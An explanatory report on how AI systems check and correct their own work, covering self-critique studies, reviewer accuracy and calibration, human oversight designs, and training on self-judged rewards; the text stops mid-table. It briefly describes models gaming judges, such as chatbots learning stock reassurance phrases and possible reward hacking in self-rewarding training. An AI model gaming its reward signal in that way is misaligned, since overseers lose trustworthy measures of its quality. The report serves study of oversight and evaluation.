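# How AI systems check their own work, with and without human supervision

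## What counts as a system checking its own work

Self-checking means an AI system judges whether its own answer, code or action is correct or safe, usually before anyone else looks at it. Most such systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Many now work as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps.

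*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin et al., 2023) measured how well models critique answers. It defines critique as the ability to identify flaws in a model's responses, and self-critique as the case where the model assesses its own. In one example, a pack of four razors costs $4, a second pack is free, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The model charged for both packs and answered that each razor costs 75 cents. When the researchers prompted the same model to analyse that answer, it caught the mistake and arrived at 25 cents.

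Checks of this kind have since become routine, though their usefulness depends on their design. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents and found that, after reaching a complete solution, the agents checked it in more than 99% of runs.

In this report, self-evaluation means that a model judges an output that it or another copy of it produced. This excludes evaluation by a different model, a person, or a program such as a test suite. In self-correction, the model also revises the output after judging it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as self-correcting even if its feedback comes from a search engine or a code interpreter. Designs are therefore easier to distinguish by who checks the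 output, what evidence the checker uses, and who acts on the verdict than by name.

### Who checks

The simplest check takes place in the same conversation. After the agent finishes, the user or the surrounding software asks whether the work is right. The model's input still contains everything that led to the output, including the false starts and the reasons for each choice. A fresh context is a new conversation in which the checker receives the output but not the process that led to it. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that receives only the change to the code and the criteria for judging it.

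How well a model checks the same output can depend on where that output appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to score patches (proposed changes to a program) from 0 to 10 for correctness. When the patch was in the user's message in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of outscoring a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and scored the patch in a single response. Telling the model that it had written the patch did not by itself produce the effect.

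A second experiment gives less reason to think that a fresh context alone helps much. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, and scored reviewers by F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Fresh-context review scored 28.6% and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference well within chance. An earlier version had reported a clear advantage for fresh-context review, but it disappeared once Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. A second review in the same conversation scored only 21.7%. The two experiments may be compatible, since the errors here were planted rather than made by the model, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker for material the model had not written.

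Using a different model as the checker is one step further from self-checking. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) lists this among four ways a checker can be independent: it can lack the original conversation, lack any memory of earlier reviews, stand outside the author's chain of command, or be a different model. None of these guarantees different mistakes, because even a different model may have learned from much the same data. Checkers also differ in whether they have the original request. Without it, a checker can judge whether the code runs sensibly but has no direct way to tell whether the code does what the user asked for.

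The last two kinds of checker are programs and people. Programs cause some confusion because they can either be the checker or supply evidence to it. A test suite is the checker if its results alone determine whether the work passes. If a model reads those results and then decides, the model is the checker and the results are evidence.

### On what evidence

A checker that only rereads the output can use only that text and what the model learned in training. Outside evidence is information that the model did not generate by reflection, such as a test result, a search result or a human label. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish the ground truth, which is the correct verdict that experimenters hold back to score the checker, from other outside evidence. Some early experiments gave the model the ground truth as feedback, a design that Kamoi and colleagues classify as unrealistic because nobody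 has the correct verdict in real use.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check is stronger when it changes the form of the work. He gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that writes the code for a screen, runs it, takes a screenshot and compares the picture with the request. Although the same agent does all of this, an error that is easy to overlook in code may be obvious in an image. But an agent can still make the same mistake twice, contrary to Meiklejohn's conclusion, because if it misreads its task, it can easily repeat the misreading in its tests. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied could run commands and tests freely, and nearly four in ten of their wrong solutions still went undetected.

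Tests that somebody else wrote have gaps too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) worked with 55 agent-written patches that passed a benchmark's own tests but failed a stricter set. The stricter tests are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 patches they may require something that wasn't requested in the original bug report.

### Who acts on the verdict

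Software can act on a verdict directly. Claude Code can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish and keep the agent from stopping until the script passes, although it lets the agent stop after eight refusals in a row. In its "auto mode", a separate model reviews commands before they run and blocks the ones that look risky. Other products only give advice. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that comments on proposed changes and leaves approval to a person.

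When a person does act, the timing changes what they can prevent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where nothing takes effect until the person contributes, from a switch, where the system proceeds by default and the person may step in. If the person is asleep, the gate holds everything back, while the switch lets everything through. An older scale of automation makes this difference look small by putting "runs if the human approves" just one level below "gives the human a limited time to veto".

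Someone who reviews a system's logs after the event can change the settings or have the system retrained, but cannot recall a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux count even a weekly review as coming in time if the system holds its decisions until the review releases them.

### What "human oversight" can mean

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. People generally use the term more broadly, for at least five activities. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that people play a part during design, at run time and afterward, while the narrower sense of the term covers only run time.

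A person may write the standard the work is checked against, such as tests for code, rules of conduct or a list of forbidden commands. This happens before the work starts, and it may be the only kind of oversight fast enough for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. A person may also label examples as right or wrong, so that a developer can train a checker on them or measure how good it is. The labeller influences every later verdict without seeing any of them. Baum and Laux object that "human in the loop" covers both this annotator and a manager who can overrule a hiring recommendation, although the two have quite different power over any given decision.

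The other three activities concern particular outputs. A person may read a model's critiques and decide whether the possible flaws it points out are real. A person may approve actions one at a time, which quickly becomes less effective even though it looks like the firmest control. Anthropic warns that after the tenth request "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through", though the company has an interest in this warning because it introduces features that reduce the number of requests. Or a person may audit records afterwards, by sampling finished work or looking for drift across many cases. Gaube and colleagues caution that in all five activities, poor design can leave people responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing.

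### An invented example: 100 patches

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 100 patches, of which 30 are correct. A reviewer, such as the same model in a fresh context, passes or rejects each one.

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patches | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong patches | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A false approval is a wrong or dangerous output that the checker lets through. There are 42 here, so the reviewer falsely approves 60% of the wrong patches. A user who receives the 70 passed patches cares more about how many of them are right, which is 28, or 40%. Without review, 30% would have been right. The rejections are very reliable, since 28 of the 30 rejected patches are wrong.

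Real checkers are also more reliable when they report an error than when they find none. When the command-line agents in the study by Luo and colleagues reported an error in their own work, they were right 93% of the time, but when they found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The false approval rate of 60% is also realistic, since Shen and colleagues measured rates from 45% to 78% across three Claude models at different effort settings.

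How much a user can trust a reviewer's pass also depends on how often the agent writes correct patches. Suppose a better agent writes 70 right patches out of 100, and the reviewer passes right and wrong patches at the same rates as before. The reviewer then passes about 65 right patches and 18 wrong ones, so 78% of what it passes is right, even though it is no better at telling right patches from wrong ones.

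If a person then examines the 70 passed patches from the original batch, keeps all 28 right ones and catches half of the 42 wrong ones, 49 patches remain, of which 57% are right. This assumes that the errors the reviewer missed are no harder for the person to catch than any others, but they may well be harder. If the person, working alone, would miss 35 of the 70 wrong patches in the original batch, the result depends on how many of those 35 the reviewer also missed.

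| The person's 35 misses, compared with the reviewer's 42 | Wrong patches left | Share of remaining patches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 7 | 80% |
| Unrelated | 21 | 57% |
| All 35 among the reviewer's 42 | 35 | 44% |

The limits come from elementary probability, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies to AI overseers. Two checkers cannot both miss more errors than the better one misses alone. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is the product of their individual miss rates (here 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% of the 70 errors). In the bottom row, the person catches as many errors as before, but the reviewer had already caught most of them. A person who missed exactly the same 42 errors as the reviewer would add nothing, and the share of errors caught would stay at 40%. The share that a real pair catches depends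 on the measured correlation between human and machine misses.

Song found that two fresh-context reviews by the same model together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. Part of that gain may come from the second model being the stronger reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the second model alone.

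AUROC is one of two further measures for a checker that gives scores. It is the chance that the checker scores a random good output above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) states the usual convention of counting a tie as half. The 100 patches form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong patch. In 784 of these, the reviewer passes the right patch and rejects the wrong one. In 1,232, it gives both the same verdict, and these ties count as 616. The AUROC is therefore 1,400 / 2,100, or 0.67. The 99%, 92% and 89% that Khullar and colleagues reported are AUROCs of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89.

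Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Suppose the reviewer attaches "90% sure this is right" to every patch it passes and "10%" to every patch it rejects. The true rates are 40% and about 7%, so it is badly overconfident about its passes and nearly correct about its rejections. The average gap, weighted by the number of patches, is 36 percentage points. This is called the expected calibration error. If the stated confidences were 40% and 7% instead, the error would fall to nearly zero, but the AUROC would remain 0.67 and the reviewer would still pass the same 42 wrong patches.

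Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a checker can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 30% of the patches in a batch are correct, a checker that answers "30%" for every patch is exactly right on average but has an AUROC of 0.5. In practice, agents tend to be both poorly calibrated and poor at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded a reviewer that predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, with an AUROC of 0.58. Rescaling its predictions removed nearly all of the calibration error, but rescaling that keeps the patches in the same order cannot make the reviewer better at telling right from wrong.

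## Models that revise answers on their own feedback

A self-correcting model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and then uses the critique to write a new answer. It may repeat this several times. Two early versions, Self-Refine and Reflexion, both date from March 2023. They are similar, but the model in Self-Refine relied only on its own feedback, while the model in Reflexion often had a test result or a signal that its last attempt had failed. Much of the later disagreement about self-correction comes from this difference.

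### How the loop works

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model and three prompts, each with a few worked examples. They first prompted the model for an answer. They then showed it the answer and prompted it for feedback that named a particular passage and a concrete change. Finally, they showed it all its earlier answers and feedback and prompted it for a better version. They repeated the feedback and revision steps until the feedback indicated that the answer was good enough, or for at most four rounds. The model received no test results, search results or labels. In one example, it wrote a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to N, commented that the loop was slow and that a formula would be faster, and rewrote the code with the formula.

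The gains were large on some tasks and almost absent on others. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, sped up 36.0% of programs with the loop and 27.3% without it. Its revised dialogue replies scored 74.6% in preference comparisons, while its first drafts scored 25.4%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the critiques, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. The maths gain grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

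*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that can attempt a task more than once. An "actor" makes an attempt, an "evaluator" scores it, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads its last few reflections before it tries again. In a simulated house, for instance, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from one desk, walked to a second desk that had no lamp, and failed. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on the first desk, and its next attempt succeeded.

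What the evaluator knew depended on the task:

- On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched.
- In the simulated house, the environment signalled when the task was complete. To decide that an attempt was going badly, the researchers used either a model's judgement or a simple rule, such as stopping the agent after 30 actions.
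- For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and ran them.

The HotpotQA signal is ground truth, which no real user could supply. But it doesn't explain the whole gain, because agents that retried their failed questions without reflections solved none of them. The programming tests are weaker outside evidence, since the agent wrote them and could build its own misreading of the task into them. Whether the loop helped depended on how often wrong code passed these tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, only 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

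### The argument for a second look

The case for the loop rests on three premises:

1. Recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.
2. The second look gives the model something that it lacked when it first answered.
3. The revision follows the critique.

If all three hold, the loop should correct some wrong answers. Accuracy will rise only if the loop corrects more answers than it spoils, which is an unstated assumption of the argument.

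The claim about recognising errors is plainly true for some tasks. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers to make 24. Finding a combination can take a long search, but checking one takes a single calculation. Similarly, a model that has named ten politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. Kamoi and colleagues accept these examples but conclude from their survey that, for the models of the time, the claim was true only for tasks with exceptionally easy checks. Many tasks have no easy check. To check a chain of reasoning in a word problem, for example, a model may have to solve the problem again, with the same chance of misreading it.

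Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, raise a more basic objection by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one at first. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already have given its best answer. On this view, asking the model to find problems only adds text to the prompt, which may push it away from that answer.

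This objection doesn't prove that self-correction is impossible. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it can't see the last line when it writes the first. A finished draft gives it information it didn't have at the start, and some answers, such as a list of politicians, are easier to check than to write. But the objection is a good reason to expect anyone who reports a gain from self-correction to explain what reviewing the draft added.

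Sometimes the feedback added only a clearer statement of the task. One Self-Refine task was to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but in the feedback step it had to identify any that were missing. ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67% after feedback and revision. Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, and a single answer then covered 81.8%. When they applied feedback and revision to this answer, coverage fell to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found a more serious flaw of the same kind. Some of the worked examples in Self-Refine's first prompts were labelled wrongly, while the prompts for the later steps were sound.

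The experiments in Reflexion separate the effects of evidence (test results) and explanation (written reflection). On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, apparently because it couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept editing it. With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each step is only four problems, so the ordering is at best suggestive, but it fits the view that reflection needs some evidence to work on.

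Early evidence suggested that models do follow critiques when they revise. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed to improve maths answers or code. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% of the failures came from a revision that mishandled good feedback. The content of the feedback also affected the result. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. Kamoi and colleagues also concluded from the wider literature that models could revise well enough when given reliable feedback, and that the difficulty was in producing it.

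### What the correct labels contributed

Huang and colleagues tested the loop with and without correct answers to check against. They used GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA, this time without access to Wikipedia. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

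| Model and test | First answer right | After the loop, with labels | After two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. The labels never gave the model the right answer. They only told the software when to stop, but a little algebra shows how much that is worth. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

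(1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *b*.

A loop that uses labels to stop at every right answer never spoils one (*b* is zero), so it can't lower accuracy, however poor the critiques are. Without labels, a strong model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 started with about 21 right answers on GSM8K for every wrong one, so to raise accuracy, the loop would have had to be more than about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

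On multiple-choice questions, the labels also help by ruling out options. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had skipped the review and picked a new option at random each time the label showed that it was wrong, it would have corrected half of its wrong answers within two rounds, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%. With review, it reached 89.7%. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing the same way, more than the 85.5% it got from reviewing its answers.

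Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. A plausible explanation for the collapse on CommonSenseQA is that the wrong options are often loosely related to the question, so a model that has just been asked to find problems with its choice can easily switch to one of them. The wording of the request made some difference. Huang and colleagues tried three versions on the newer GPT-4-Turbo, including one in which they told the model that its answer might well be correct. After two rounds, its maths score was between 90% and 91%, down from 91.5% at the start.

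One round of the loop takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five. A user could instead use those calls to make fresh attempts and take the most common answer. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, three attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%, and nine raised it to 88.2%. So even when the loop improves on the first answer, it may help less than using the same number of calls for fresh attempts.

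Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that a model may be able to improve the style or safety of a reply, since it can often tell whether a text is inappropriate even when it can't find a mistake in its own calculation.

### What tools add

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, kept the loop but let the model consult a tool before it wrote its critique. For factual questions the tool was Google search. For maths, where the model writes a short program to compute the answer, it was a Python interpreter that returned error messages and results. To make text less offensive, the model used Perspective, a service that scores toxicity. The researchers then ran the same loop with the tools removed. These are the results for ChatGPT:

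| Task | First answer | Revised with the tool | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| SVAMP (maths) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Chance of toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

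For factual questions, most of the improvement depended on search. This is to be expected, because a model that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to learn it by rereading its answer.

The maths results in CRITIC only partly support Gou and colleagues' emphasis on feedback from tools as crucial. With an older model, text-davinci-003, removing the interpreter turned a gain of 2.1 points on GSM8K into a loss of 1.8. But ChatGPT still gained 4.5 points on GSM8K without the interpreter, compared with 5.7 with it, and 12 points on TabMWP, compared with 14. These gains are hard to reconcile with a flat claim that models of that generation could not correct their own reasoning. A weak first prompt might explain some of the improvement, as it did in the concept-writing task, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

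Perspective's toxicity scores were used both to guide the revisions and to grade them, so the fall from 19.2% to 4.0% shows that ChatGPT can lower a score it is given. Readers might not find the revised text less offensive.

A comparison can also overstate the loop's benefit if only the checker has the tool. Kamoi and colleagues call such a design unfair when the model could have used the tool for its first answer, as with web search. Running code is different, because the code has to be written before it can be run. Gou and colleagues tested a version in which ChatGPT searched before its first answer. The loop improved on these stronger first answers on two datasets, raising accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but accuracy fell from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA.

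Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case in which a model improved its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside evidence, when the task was much easier to check than to do, or when developers had trained the model on many corrections, often more than 100,000. They also noted that most studies of prompting alone had used simple requests for feedback, which left room for improvement.

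### Reasoning models

The models described so far wrote an answer and stopped. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train its 2024 model o1 to try different strategies and detect its own mistakes. Such models do much of their critique and revision before anyone sees a first answer.

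In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly measured how well models correct errors in their own reasoning. They let a model write the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution. A second model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or "60% more than $5" in place of "60% of $5". The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it, without being told about the error.

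With an inserted error, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on GSM8K fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, dropped from 95.2% to 66.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, dropped from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest model in the study fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues emphasise that even non-reasoning models sometimes wrote "wait" and corrected the error. In their view, training for reasoning strengthens an ability that was already there. The size of the gap between R1 and the rest seems at least as important. The researchers also point out that inserted errors may be unusually easy to catch, since they contradict the problem in ways that a model's natural mistakes often don't.

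QwQ's recovery also depended on which model the altered opening came from. When it came from a different model, QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K was only 24.0%, apparently because its output lacked the usual self-questioning. R1 scored 87.0% in the same test.

If a model already checks its work as it goes, a correction loop after the answer is finished has less left to correct. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions. Averaged over several models, Reflexion without tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six sets on which it was tested, while with tools it raised accuracy on all six by 2 to 8 points. These results match the older findings. Self-Refine, however, raised accuracy on all six sets without tools, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues.

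The largest of those gains is questionable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Unless CorrectBench removed the options, the starting accuracy is worse than chance, and the first answers must have lost marks for some reason other than lack of knowledge, such as a format the grader couldn't read. The second pass may only have recovered those marks. The gains of 1 to 8 points on the other sets are more believable, and may reflect models having become better at critiquing answers since 2023.

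Tie and colleagues report that extra correction adds little for reasoning models and takes longer. Their evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1. DeepSeek-V3's scores changed little, but QwQ improved on most of the datasets, so the finding may not hold for every reasoning model.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetical. On three of the hardest sets, Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones. With CoVe, a method in which the model checks its answer by asking itself questions, it fixed 40.8% and spoiled 7.5%. By the formula above, those rates raise accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right. With RARR, which looks for evidence on the web, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the limit is about 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers on GSM8K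 were 95.8% right. If the CoVe rates carried over to that test, the loop would lower its accuracy by more than five points. Unless models also become less likely to spoil right answers, a loop can become harmful as they improve, even if their critiques are no worse than before.

### Whether revisions follow good feedback

The early studies mostly blamed bad critiques and assumed models would act on good ones. Two 2026 studies tested that assumption.

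In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a program. They set tasks that the program could check exactly, such as writing a text of a certain number of words that contains certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every unmet requirement, for example that the text was twelve words too long. The model had up to eight revisions to meet all the requirements.

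Success rates for the 19 models, averaged over three kinds of task, ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 99.0%, but some capable models did much worse. GLM-5.2 reached 75.7%, no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Better first drafts don't explain the differences. When models revised identical drafts in a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B still beat three models of similar or somewhat larger size by 42 to 77 percentage points. It also succeeded more often with the other models' drafts than with its own.

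When the program asked one Qwen model to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty, the typical change in length was zero. Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained a draft that exactly repeated an earlier one. Once a model had repeated a draft, it was much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers controlled for how far the draft was from its target.

Jiang and colleagues took drafts on which two of the models had got stuck and deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the draft and the feedback. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. On other tasks and with other models, deleting the conversation sometimes increased repetition.

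The study's title is somewhat too pessimistic about the best models, which made nearly all the changes requested in the feedback. Counting words is also a narrow skill. A critic of a proof or a plan seldom specifies exactly what to change and may be wrong, so a model that obeyed every criticism would make some answers worse.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied that harder case with 4,181 competition maths problems. Copies of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, filled every role. In the first arrangement, a planner broke the problem down, a solver answered it, and a reviewer either passed the answer or sent it back. In the second, three equal copies discussed a shared answer and had to approve it unanimously.

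The separate reviewer's warnings were more reliable: when it raised one, there was a real error 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the group. But the answer changed after only 33.6% of its correct and useful warnings, compared with 93.5% in the group. Reviews led to a repair 5.1% of the time with the separate reviewer and 28.6% of the time in the group. The group also solved more problems overall, 89.2% against 85.2%.

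Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make the solver respond to criticism. Requiring it to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. They don't claim that the position of the criticism explains the whole difference, because the two arrangements also differ in who sees the answer and who must approve it. For example, a group that needs unanimity will almost inevitably change an answer if one member objects to it.

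These final scores include retries after an outside evaluator had rejected an answer, which is much the same help that labels gave in the 2023 experiments. The first submissions are more informative about self-correction because they were made before any outside feedback. A single copy of the model got 57.4% of them right, the arrangement with a reviewer 72.8%, and the group 78.6%. So on hard problems, a model's review of its own work can now accompany a large gain in accuracy. Over all attempts, the arrangement with a reviewer used about eight times as many tokens per problem as the single copy, and the group about thirteen times as many. Yang and colleagues didn't equalise the computation before the first submission, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking rather than from the reviews.

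## Self-judgement as a training signal

In the loops described so far, a bad critique can spoil only the answer it is about. When developers train a model on its own verdicts, a mistaken verdict can also affect the model's answers to future questions. This is because training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

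A judge's consistent biases do more damage than its random errors, which largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts. If the judge slightly favors long answers, for example, its verdicts keep pushing the model toward longer ones. A model with the same bias is unlikely to detect it, so the correction usually has to come from outside. The four designs below are ordered roughly by how much people contribute to the verdict, from a short list of principles to expert scores for individual proofs.

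### Principles in place of labels

Developers usually taught early chatbots to avoid harm by paying people to compare pairs of answers. They trained a preference model to predict their choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score well on it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept this procedure but had a model make the comparisons about harm.

People wrote 16 principles for the model to follow. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 requests meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It critiqued and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and a related model used a randomly chosen principle to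 pick the less harmful answer in each pair. The researchers trained a preference model on these picks.

The only ground truth about harm in this design is the set of principles, as the model interprets them. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, so the claim that the principles are the only human oversight applies only to harm.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and about as helpful. It also almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one. The earlier crowdworkers, whose labels trained the other model, had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap, although rewriting a principle is much cheaper than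 collecting the labels again.

Even the largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms of its own answers, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. The rewritten answers scored almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a rewrite.

Too much training made the chatbot harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The preference model presumably scored such phrases highly, so the chatbot learned to use them whether or not they suited the prompt. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage over-reaction, which seemed to help.

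### A judge that changes with the model

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the chatbot trains against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both chatbot and judge, so the judge changed during training too. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings.

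After that, the model produced its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to give the first and less likely to give the second. The researchers repeated this once with the improved model.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the self-judged rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The model also became a better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs without the judging examples, 78.7% with them, and 81.7% after both self-judged rounds. The judging examples, which came from human rankings, therefore added 13.6 points, and the self-judged rounds added 3. Even that small gain is surprising, because those rounds used no new human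 judgements.

The average answer also became more than twice as long. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length rather than quality. The researchers compared 50 sets of answers without knowing which model had written each one, and they also preferred the later models' answers, but people can favour length too. Yuan and colleagues did not determine whether their method leads to reward hacking. Once the loop starts, nothing outside it would correct a judge that rewarded the wrong things.

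The gains were smallest in maths and reasoning. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), this was a general weakness of self-rewarding methods, even after researchers added a step in which the model judged its own judgements.

### Training the second attempt

Maths and programming offer a firmer standard, because software can compare an answer with the correct one or run tests on code. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used such checks to train a model to improve its answer on a second attempt, a method they call SCoRe. The checks are available only during training, so afterwards the model has to decide without them whether its first answer needs changing.

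The obvious way to teach correction is by imitation. Kumar and colleagues collected corrections from Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained the model to reproduce the successful ones. They also tried pairing its wrong answers with right ones. For each version, they tested the effect of adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Problems fixed | Problems spoiled |
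|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
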